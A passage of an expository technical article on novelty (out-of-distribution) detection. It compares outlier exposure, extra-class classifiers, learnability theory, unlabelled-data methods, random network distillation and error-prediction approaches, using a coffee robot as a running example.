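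Irrelevant features do so much damage because their ordinary variation can hide a large shift in a relevant one. If a detector uses 768 independent features, each with variance 1, and a novel input shifts one of them by five standard deviations, the expected squared distance from the mean rises by 25. For familiar inputs, that distance averages 768 with a standard deviation of 39, so the increase is smaller than the ordinary variation and the AUROC is about 0.67. A detector that used only the shifted feature would have an AUROC above 0.999.

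The developer can't simply pick that feature in advance. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Larger encoders reduce the problem slowly. With the largest version of DINOv2, the error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best standard detector still performed much worse than the oracle.

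Some of the oracle error that the paper labels "indistinguishable" and calls irreducible may be avoidable, because the oracle is linear and can separate familiar from unfamiliar features only with a flat boundary. If unfamiliar features formed a ball inside a ring of familiar ones, a linear oracle would do no better than guessing, while a curved boundary would separate them perfectly. The finding about irrelevant features is better supported, because the same detector improved once it had information about the novel inputs.

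### The information each repair adds

The background ratio gets an explicit background density q(x) from altered images, and the complexity correction gets one from a compressor. Most of the other repairs use an implicit one. DoSE, for example, flags images whose statistics have values that are rare among familiar images, which amounts to a density ratio with a uniform background over those statistics instead of over pixels. Feature-based scores likewise assume a uniform background over the features. WAIC instead uses how much the density estimate changes when training is repeated, which a single density can't show.

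The repairs can succeed without contradicting the argument that p(x) alone is not enough, because they add information through the choice of background, statistic or encoder. How much this helps depends on how well the choice suits the inputs the system encounters. The tissue images are the clearest example, because the same detector went from poor to fairly good when the encoder had been trained on the right kind of image.

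For the coffee robot, an encoder trained on many photographs is probably the best of these options. It would likely give a vase features quite unlike those of mugs and ingredients. But it might also give a freshly painted worktop unfamiliar features, so nuisance novelty would remain a problem.

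## Can novelty be taught with labelled examples?

A developer can replace some of the guesswork in the repairs described so far with examples of novel inputs. For the coffee robot, the developer could photograph worktops with vases, plants and phones on them, label the pictures as unfamiliar, and train the network to tell them from pictures of ordinary worktops. Pictures of freshly painted worktops could be labelled as familiar, so that the robot learns to ignore new paint. But the robot will also meet objects that nobody thought to photograph, so the method is only useful if the network recognises those as unfamiliar too.

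### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested whether a network that has learned from one broad collection of outliers can recognise other kinds. They started with ordinary classifiers, which give each of K classes a probability f_c(x), and used the negative of the highest probability as the novelty score. They then fine-tuned each classifier to minimise

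E_familiar[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′)]

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y is the correct class. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, the second term for an outlier is 2.30 if each class gets 0.1, and 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

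For networks trained on small images, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of web pictures, and removed any pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K without the classes in the standard ImageNet, and for text, sentences from Wikipedia. They tested on other datasets and did not tune the method to them. The table gives averages over the test sets, with the false positive rate measured at 95% recall.

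| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These are large gains, and the text classifiers improved by similar amounts. But a collection as broad as 80 Million Tiny Images probably contains something like most ordinary photographs, so the "unseen" test sets often contained kinds of images already present in the training outliers. The house-number classifier is better evidence of transfer. After training with natural images as outliers, it was better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs.

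The variety of the outlier examples mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues used classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, ten classes gave an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.785 and thirty gave 0.851. (Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how rare the outliers are.) Further classes added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the tiny images barely reduced performance. When CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers instead, its ten classes barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

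The outliers also need to resemble the familiar data in superficial features, such as formatting. Otherwise the network could use those features to tell the two apart and learn nothing about content. In the text experiments, detection improved when the researchers preprocessed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar text.

Outlier exposure can also correct a density model. For each pair of a familiar image and an outlier, the added loss is

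max{0, D + log p(x_outlier) − log p(x_familiar)}

where D is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the familiar image's log-likelihood is higher by at least D, which is 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image. Two epochs of this training raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.158 to 0.758, and the average over eight test sets from 0.658 to 0.837. The flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained against faces alone had learned nothing useful about house numbers, so more varied outliers seem to transfer better. The transfer was still only partial. To catch 95% of the house numbers, the corrected model would have had to flag 87% of the familiar photographs.

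### What a familiar-versus-outlier classifier learns

It is easier to see why transfer is partial in a simpler version with no classes to predict. Suppose a network outputs c(x), its estimate of the probability that x is an outlier, and trains on equal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers. Let p_in and p_out be the two densities at x. The contribution of x to the average loss is

−½ [p_out log c + p_in log(1 − c)]

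The derivative with respect to c is zero when p_out (1 − c) = p_in c, so the best possible output is

c = p_out / (p_in + p_out)

An optimal classifier trained to separate familiar inputs from labelled outliers gives each input an outlier probability that rises with p_out/p_in, the input's density among outliers divided by its density among familiar inputs. These probabilities rank inputs as Bayes' rule requires if novel inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the training outliers. Training on unequal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers would change the probabilities but not the ranking.

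If the outliers are uniform noise, p_out is a constant u and the classifier's output becomes u / (p_in + u), which is highest where p_in is lowest. The classifier therefore ranks inputs in the same order as a detector that flags low densities. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel used this connection in 2005 to treat the search for low-density regions as a classification problem. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to deep networks and argued that it helps explain why density does badly on images. A classifier can learn to tell photographs of cats from random pixels without learning how cats differ from dogs.

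The two designs can therefore be seen as one method with different outliers, but they can disagree sharply about a given input:

| Input | p_in | p_out | Classifier output c | −log p_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 13.8 |

The density detector flags C first and B last, while the classifier flags B first and puts C in the middle. For the robot, B might be a wine glass, which stands on some familiar worktops but appears more often in the outlier pictures. C might be a tortoise, which almost never appears in either.

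The 0.50 for C is also much less reliable than the other two outputs. If we treat each density as the share of pictures that fall in a small region around the input, then with 10,000 pictures of each kind we would expect about 500 familiar pictures and 1,000 outliers near B, but only 0.01 of each near C. The training set will almost certainly contain no pictures near C, so the network's real output there depends on how it extrapolates and could be anything from 0 to 1.

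The classifier can extrapolate badly. Suppose the network uses a single feature, which follows N(0, 1) for familiar inputs and N(4, 1) for outliers. The best output is then 1 / (1 + e^(8−4x)). At x = −10, ten standard deviations from the average familiar input, it is about 10⁻²¹. The classifier assigns almost no probability to this input being an outlier, because it lies on the opposite side of the familiar inputs from the training outliers, whereas a density detector would flag it.

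One remedy is to add some noise to the outliers. If a tenth of the outliers came from a uniform distribution with density 0.001, the best output would rise to 0.99 for C, stay at 0.05 for A, and drop only to 0.64 for B. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly recommend outliers that cover the whole input space, so that the best output is at least defined everywhere. But with images, uniform noise would almost never produce anything like a tortoise.

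### Adding a "none of these" class

A developer can combine the outlier detector with the robot's ordinary classifier by giving the classifier one more output, for "none of these". The probability of that class is then the novelty score, and its best value is the same c as before. Outlier exposure has no such output, but Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that it estimates c implicitly. If λ matches the ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, the best probability for a known class y is

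(1 − c) p(y | x) + c/K

where p(y | x) is what an ideal ordinary classifier would give. The highest of these probabilities depends on both c and how sure that classifier is, so outlier exposure mixes novelty with ambiguity. With ten classes, a familiar-looking input (c = 0.1) that could equally belong to either of two classes gets a highest probability of 0.46. A much more doubtful input (c = 0.5) that clearly resembles one class gets 0.55. The detector flags the first one sooner, much as it might flag the two identical mugs before a strange object that looks like a mug.

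This mixing can help when the training outliers are a poor guide to novel inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and web photographs from OpenImages as the outliers. The table shows the percentage of novel images that each detector missed when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. The last column averages seven test sets.

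| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 47.9 | 60.4 | 76.0 | 53.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6 | 54.1 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Extra class, scored by its own probability | 2.4 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| Extra class, scored by the likeliest known class | 7.5 | 55.2 | 6.3 | 16.5 |

The network with the extra class missed only 0.05% of new OpenImages pictures, the kind it had trained on. It missed 72% of CIFAR-100 pictures, more than the plain classifier, which had no training on outliers. A separate network trained only to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages missed 84% of CIFAR-100 pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web pictures, so these networks may have learned partly to recognise how a picture was collected. Scoring by the most likely known class reduced the extra-class network's misses on CIFAR-100 from 72%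 to 55%.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found the extra class less competitive than outlier exposure, but averaged over five experimental settings, the extra class missed 19.3% of novel inputs and outlier exposure missed 19.5%. The choice between the two methods seems to matter much less than the choice of outliers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a deliberately narrow test of the extra class. The researchers trained a network to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". When tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, the network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They concluded that an extra class works only when the training outliers are similar to the test outliers.

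A more recent experiment contradicts the strong form of this conclusion. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained networks to recognise four diseases of apple leaves, with healthy leaves as a fifth class. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel its pictures. These are the AUROCs on three kinds of image that were not in the training data:

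| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Two differences between the experiments probably explain the disagreement. ImageNet-O is far more varied than cups and skyscrapers. Shah's familiar classes are also all apple leaves, so a network can learn "not an apple leaf" as a single rule. Keyboards and porcupines have no such common feature. The simplest way to separate them from cups and skyscrapers may be a rule such as "furry things and things with keys are familiar". That rule would also classify a hamster as familiar.

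Shah's test was also fairly easy in that it did not include leaves of other crops or apple leaves with an unknown disease, which a farmer would be more likely to photograph than a car. The comparison between methods isn't quite even either, because the extra-class network started from general ImageNet weights while the other two started from a finished leaf classifier. The results show that an extra class can transfer to new kinds of outlier, but not that it would catch a new disease.

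The *energy* in the table is another novelty score computed from a classifier's outputs. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score called a logit, f_c. The energy is −log Σ exp(f_c), and an input with high energy counts as novel. Subtracting 8 from every logit raises the energy by 8 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so energy retains information that the probabilities discard. Fine-tuning pushes the energy of familiar inputs below one limit and the energy of outliers above another. After this training, one of Shah's leaf images had an energy of −9.4 and a flower had an energy of −1.4.

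The same training improved the network's features. Shah also scored images by their distance to the five nearest training images in feature space, which needs no outliers at the scoring stage. Against flowers, this score's AUROC rose from 0.81 with the original classifier's features to 0.98 after energy fine-tuning. Labelled outliers used in training can therefore help a detector that compares new images only with familiar data.

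### Synthetic outliers

If suitable outliers are hard to collect, a developer can try to generate them. Hendrycks and colleagues first did this by distorting familiar images with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the look of the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers.

They also tested an earlier method that uses a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), an image generator that learns by competing with a second network. The GAN produces images near the boundaries between the familiar classes, and the classifier learns to be unsure about them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this raised the average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while fine-tuning the same network with real outliers raised it to 0.972.

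VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates features instead of images. It fits a Gaussian to the network's features for each class, draws samples, and keeps those with the lowest density as outliers. The network then learns to separate these outliers from the features of real familiar inputs. This avoids having to generate realistic images or collect real outliers.

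But these outliers are sampled from the same kind of Gaussian that the Mahalanobis distance uses, so they contain no information about what real novel inputs look like. If the network's features don't distinguish dogs from cats, artificial features around the cat examples won't represent dogs. VOS can still help by changing how the network arranges its features during training. For the robot, it might sharpen the boundary around mugs without adding any information about vases.

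### The cost for familiar things that look different

Training on outliers can also make a network worse at classifying familiar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure made the network better at detecting most kinds of new object, though not MNIST digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under covariate shift, which was tested with photographs of the same ten classes from other sources and with artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

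The researchers attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a large and diverse set of images. The source of the outliers may also have contributed. They appear to come from ImageNet, as do many of the test photographs, so the network could have learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of novelty. That would not explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy, but they tested on unaltered familiar images. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 95.1%, and in Shah's it rose slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible. However, the network with the 10% loss also became noticeably less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It was trained with outliers from the start, while Hendrycks and Shah fine-tuned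 classifiers that were already trained, which may reduce accuracy less.

For a deployed system, performance under covariate shift matters more than performance on unaltered test images. A robot trained on many pictures of strange kitchens might become worse at recognising its usual mug on a repainted worktop.

### What any learner has to assume

Better training methods can't remove the need for assumptions about novel inputs. Fang and others studied this formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their setting, a learner sees only familiar examples. It knows a list of possible pairs of familiar and novel distributions, but not which pair is real. If a share α of deployment inputs is novel, the learner's error is

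(1 − α) × (false positive rate) + α × (share of novel inputs missed)

Detection is *learnable* if, given enough familiar examples, the learner's error can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, whichever of the candidate pairs of familiar and novel distributions is the real one. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy and proved that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. They noted that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice.

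Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. If the learner knows only that the two distributions have disjoint supports, no rule can guarantee an error below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. When a tenth of inputs are novel, this limit is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 error of a system that never flags anything.

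The reason is that a finite set of examples doesn't show whether an input outside it is familiar or novel. Suppose the robot has seen 1,000 objects out of endlessly many. Any unseen object could belong to the familiar distribution or be novel, and the robot's training data would look the same either way. This result disproved the 2022 paper's conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple family of rules contains a perfect one.

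Garov and Chaudhuri then worked out which further assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption | Learnable? | Rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs don't overlap | No | – |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Accept anything within τ of a training example |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar density varies smoothly | Yes | Accept regions where the estimated density is high |
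| They don't overlap, and the novel density varies smoothly | Yes | Accept small balls around the training examples |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | – |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Accept the smallest convex region that contains the training examples |

"Smoothly" means the density can't change faster than a known limit. The third row gives Bishop's design some theoretical support, because it shows that flagging low-density inputs works if familiar and novel inputs are disjoint and the familiar density is smooth. Zhang and colleagues assumed that photographs and house numbers are disjoint.

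"Learnable" in the table is a weak guarantee, since the number of examples required can depend on the unknown distribution. Under the distance and smoothness assumptions, a developer can fix the number in advance if the familiar region has a known maximum size, but it may be enormous. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes roughly 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10^d in d. CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 11, which would require around 100 billion examples. This is a worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are better behaved.

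These theorems concern learners trained without outliers, but labelled outliers don't remove the problem. The robot can learn from labelled pictures of vases that vases are novel. The pictures don't rule out a world where it will also meet tortoises, or show whether a tortoise would count as familiar. The developer has to assume that novel inputs in deployment will resemble the labelled ones in ways the network has learned to use. This assumption failed for hamsters in the experiment with keyboards and porcupines, and held for flowers in the experiment with apple leaves.

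### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

The main reply to this problem is that deployed systems collect relevant outliers themselves. A fleet of coffee robots would record thousands of real worktops a day, some with vases on them. A network can learn from these pictures even if nobody has labelled them.

Suppose a share π of the deployment data is novel, so that its density is p_mixed = (1 − π) p_in + π p_out. A classifier that learns to tell the original training data from this mixture ranks inputs by

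p_mixed / p_in = (1 − π) + π (p_out / p_in)

This rises with p_out/p_in, so the ranking is the same as with labelled outliers, but the differences between outputs are much smaller. If π is 0.1, the classifier's best outputs for A, B and C in the earlier example are 0.475, 0.524 and 0.5, instead of 0.05, 0.67 and 0.5. A network therefore needs more data to learn these differences accurately.

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced a method of this kind called WOODS. It trains the detector to flag as many unlabelled deployment inputs as possible, while keeping false alarms on known familiar inputs below a limit and keeping the ordinary classifier accurate. This limit means the detector can flag many more deployment inputs only by finding the novel ones. WOODS outperformed existing methods when the novel test inputs were of the same kind as those in the unlabelled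 data.

A later method, SAL, picks out likely outliers from the unlabelled data and trains a classifier on them. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) tested it with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and mixtures in which 10% of the images were outliers. The average AUROC over five outlier datasets was 0.995. But each test used the same kind of outlier as the mixture, so a detector that learned from a mixture with house numbers was then tested on house numbers. This is a fair test if the next month of deployment resembles the last, but it doesn't measure how well the detector finds new kinds of outlier.

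Shah's experiment was harder in that the outliers in the unlabelled mixture came from ImageNet-O, while the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. WOODS had AUROCs of 0.777 on cars, 0.874 on textures and 0.762 on flowers. The plain classifier scored 0.482 on cars and 0.775 on textures, so the unlabelled data helped on both. Outlier exposure, which used the same outliers with labels, did better than WOODS on all three test sets.

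WOODS was also difficult to train. In Shah's first attempts, the weight on one constraint kept growing until it dominated training, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to slow the weight's growth, cap it, and raise the limit on false alarms from 5% to 10%.

About half of Shah's mixture was novel. Shah suggests that deployed systems would see an even higher proportion, which would help the method. The SAL experiments used 10%, on the more plausible grounds that most deployment data is familiar. Even 10% may be too high. If one kitchen in 10,000 has a vase on the worktop, pictures of 100,000 different kitchens would include about ten vases, and the network would have to find them without labels. A person could review the pictures that the robots rated most unusual and label the vases, much as developers of safety classifiers add newly discovered types of failure to the training data.

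The derivation also assumes that the familiar part of the deployment data still follows the training distribution. If owners repaint their worktops, the new colours will be more common in deployment than in training, and the classifier will learn to treat them as novel. SCONE, an extension of WOODS, tries to prevent this by including altered familiar inputs in the mixture and training the detector to accept them. Shah did not test SCONE, because the training already altered the leaf images heavily and further changes would have made them unrecognisable.

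Unlabelled data also arrives late. The fleet can learn about vases only after some of its robots have encountered them, and those robots need a novelty signal that does not depend on earlier examples of vases.

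## Can a second model learn to measure surprise?

A robot that meets its first vase may have no labelled pictures of vases, but it can still check its own predictions. For instance, it can predict its next camera image and compare that prediction with the actual image a moment later. No one has to label the image, and a large error can count as a sign of novelty.

### The noisy television

*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) uses errors of this kind to train simulated robots. Several small networks predict the robot's next state in compressed form, and the squared difference from the actual next state counts as surprise. The robot then trains more often on the experiences with the highest surprise.

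Raw prediction error is less suitable as a warning because some familiar things are impossible to predict. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard thought experiment, the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent rewarded for every prediction error finds a television showing static and stays in front of it, since it can never predict the next picture.

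Suppose the brightness of each pixel on the television is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, however long the robot trains. If the robot misjudges the brightness of a vase by 0.2 at every pixel, the squared error is only 0.04. Any threshold low enough to flag the vase would also flag the television.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

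- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks the information or the capacity to predict it.
- Training failed to find the best available solution.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a shortage of similar training examples. One way to isolate this kind of error is to measure how much the prediction improves after the model trains on the new input. The improvement would be close to zero for static that a robot has already watched for an hour. Burda and colleagues thought such methods needed too much computation to run at scale, so they changed what the model has to predict.

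### Random network distillation

Their method, *random network distillation* (RND), was meant to reward game-playing agents for exploring new places. It works as follows:

1. Create a *target* network g with random weights, and never train it.
2. Create a *predictor* network u with different random weights.
3. Run the familiar inputs through both networks, and train the predictor to reduce the squared difference ‖u(x) − g(x)‖².
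4. Use the same squared difference as the novelty score for a new input.

The target network's outputs have no meaning, but they are always the same for a given input, and a predictor with the same architecture has enough capacity to match them. This removes randomness and insufficient capacity, two of the four causes of prediction error. It only partly solves the noisy-television problem, because each frame of static is a new image. The score for static falls only if what the predictor learned from earlier frames carries over to later ones.

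A small example shows why the error should be larger on unfamiliar inputs, and when it isn't. Suppose the target and predictor networks each multiply two features by two weights and add the results. The target's weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and the predictor's start at 0.1 and 0.6. The second feature is always zero in the familiar data, so training moves the predictor's first weight to 0.8 and leaves the second at 0.6.

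| Input | Target's output | Predictor's output after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), familiar | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| (3, 1), second feature appears | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| (30, 0), first feature ten times larger | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The score flags the input with the new feature but misses (30, 0), which a density model would probably rate as extremely unlikely. The error depends on what the training data left undetermined, which is not the same as distance from the data. It also depends on the predictor's starting weights. If the second weight had happened to start at −0.5, the score would have missed the new feature too. Practical versions reduce this risk by giving both networks many outputs and averaging the squared differences.

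Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, compared the RND error with the disagreement within a *deep ensemble*, a group of networks trained from different random starting points. In the idealised case of infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, half the average RND error over K outputs has exactly the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

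The small case agrees with this on average. Ensemble members would all learn the same first weight, but each would keep its own random second weight. RND compares two such random weights, and their difference has twice the variance of a single weight, which explains the factor of one half.

In simulations with 10 training points, the gap between the two measures shrank as the networks got wider. Unlike infinitely wide networks, networks of ordinary width learn new features during training, and Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens in them. Their formula for the variance contains the training inputs but not the labels, so in the idealised, infinitely wide case the score doesn't reflect which differences matter to the task, and fresh paint could raise it as much as a vase does.

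If a predictor were good enough to copy the target everywhere, its error would be low even on novel inputs. Burda and colleagues tested for this using handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed. The error on new examples of the other digit fell as its share of the mixture grew, so the predictor had not simply learned to copy the target from the zeros.

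That result is reassuring for digits, but others have reported problems elsewhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two serious drawbacks. The method needs a properly initialised random network, and its signal fades as the predictor adapts. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* that the scores were inconsistent and not discriminating enough. To address this, they train the predictor on several random networks instead of one.

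### Can it recognise unfamiliar actions?

The main dispute over RND as a detector comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. The agent's estimates of how well an action would turn out are unreliable for actions outside the record. A common remedy is to subtract a novelty penalty from those estimates, so the signal used to reward exploration instead encourages the agent to stay with familiar actions.

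*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) called RND the natural choice for this penalty but used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder instead. Its inputs were lists of numbers describing a simulated body and its movements. It suggested that RND might work better on images, because random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features from them.

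In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on a simulated two-legged walker and got a very different result. They scored the recorded actions, the same actions with varying amounts of added noise, and random actions. RND separated the recorded actions from the others about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did.

Nikulin and colleagues searched the earlier project's code for an explanation. The one difference they found was that its predictor had two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that is too small can't match the target even on familiar actions, so familiar and unfamiliar actions may both score high. But the earlier publication didn't list its final settings, and they drew no firm conclusion. They also found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes matched it on unfamiliar actions, so they kept the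 two the same size. A developer would find it harder to notice that a predictor is too large, because the problem appears only on novel inputs, whereas a predictor that is too small has high error on familiar data.

Although the score separated the actions, the agent at first performed poorly because it couldn't follow the score's slope to actions with a low penalty. Changing how the target network combined the body's state with the action fixed this. The predictor's design also mattered, with average performance on six tasks ranging from 67.3 to 99.9 across four designs. A deployed warning system doesn't need a score whose slope an agent can follow, so the poor early results of RND agents are weak evidence about RND's value as an alarm.

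*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) also tested RND, using simulated robots given goals outside their training data. A method that measured uncertainty with an ensemble succeeded 67.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% when it used RND instead and 62.1% for an older method.

### Penalising unusual answers

A 2026 experiment applied the idea to language models. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers to a question, a *reward model* scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. As N grows, accuracy first rises, then falls as the search starts to find answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

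Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalized unfamiliar answers. They trained a small predictor to reproduce a hidden layer of the reward model, rather than a random network. They trained it on ordinary answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When selecting an answer, they subtracted the scaled prediction error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

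| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 17.3, falling to 1.7 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3, falling to 80.3 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 |

The penalty clearly limited the damage, even on the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which the predictor had not trained on. On those two sets, the system did best without the reward model. This is partly because the reward model was so bad. At N = 512, the answer it scored highest on a BIG-Bench Hard question was correct only 1.7% of the time.

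It is less clear what the penalty detects. The predictor learned from the language model's ordinary answers, both right and wrong, so a low error means that an answer is typical. In one published example, the penalty moved a long, incorrect answer from 1st to 996th among 1,000. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it didn't follow the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers rather than recognising bad reasoning.

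The experiment also included ordinary RND with a random target. At a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% with the random target and 81.0% with the reward model's features. The reward model alone scored 71.2% in this comparison. These results mostly support using prediction error on features a network has already learned, though Yu and colleagues count them in favour of RND-style detection. This fits the finding that the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of density model.

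More accurate predictors did not help either. Predictors with the full architecture reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately as lightweight ones, but accuracy at the largest N was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that the better predictors also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers. Nikulin and colleagues had the same problem with large predictors.

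### Deciding what to remember

In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) used prediction error to decide which images a system should store. A frozen, pretrained encoder, either DINOv2 or I-JEPA, first converts each image into features. A small predictor then receives the features with some parts masked and predicts the missing parts. The system stores the image only if the prediction error exceeds a threshold.

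The error separated new classes from those the small predictor had trained on with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0. The new classes were unfamiliar to the predictor, but the encoder's training images probably included many of the same kinds of object, as with some of the feature-based density models. The result may therefore not carry over to objects that are unfamiliar to both.

The gate reduced storage but did not help the system remember old classes better. Mouchon presented 1,000 ImageNet classes in 50 groups and then tested the system on the oldest ones. With DINOv2, accuracy was 84.2% when the system stored only surprising images and 83.7% when it stored everything, a difference well within the variation one might expect between runs. The gated version stored about half as many examples.

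In a second system, a novelty score determines whether a vision-language model is told to answer, to hedge, or to admit that it doesn't recognise something and ask for an explanation. The score had an AUROC of 0.966 for separating concepts the system had been taught from ones it had not, compared with 0.618 for the model's stated confidence. Mouchon calls the scores in both systems surprise, but this one measures how little an input resembles anything in memory, so the result is not evidence for prediction error.

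### Predicting the main model's errors

The signals so far come from a side task, and a large error on a side task doesn't mean the robot will do its real job badly. Another option is to train the second model to predict the main model's errors directly.

Yoo and Kweon did this in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019), in order to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. They attached a small module to the main network that reads its internal features and outputs a single number, the predicted loss. Both parts train together on labelled examples. Because the main network's losses shrink as it learns, the module only has to put pairs of examples in the right order. If example i has the larger true loss and the module's predictions are l̂_i and l̂_j, the training penalty is

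max(0, 1 − (l̂_i − l̂_j))

With predictions of 0.5 and 0.3 the penalty is 0.8, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 1.

This design has two weaknesses as a novelty score. First, the losses come from the main network's training examples, and a large network can eventually fit nearly all of those, including ones it would have got wrong just before training on them. Second, the predicted loss includes noise, so a perfect loss predictor would give the television a high score forever because predictions about static are always wrong.

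Lahlou and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in 2021 with *direct epistemic uncertainty prediction* (DEUP). For a fixed training set, it works roughly like this:

1. Leave out part of the training data, train the main model on the rest, and record its errors on the part left out. Repeat with other parts.
2. Train an *error predictor* e(x) on these out-of-sample errors.
3. Estimate the noise a(x), the error that even the best possible model would make at x. Repeated measurements of the same input are one way to do this.
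4. Use the *excess error*, e(x) − a(x), as the score.

If data arrives over time, the system can record its error on each new example before training on it, which gives an out-of-sample error without a separate held-out set.

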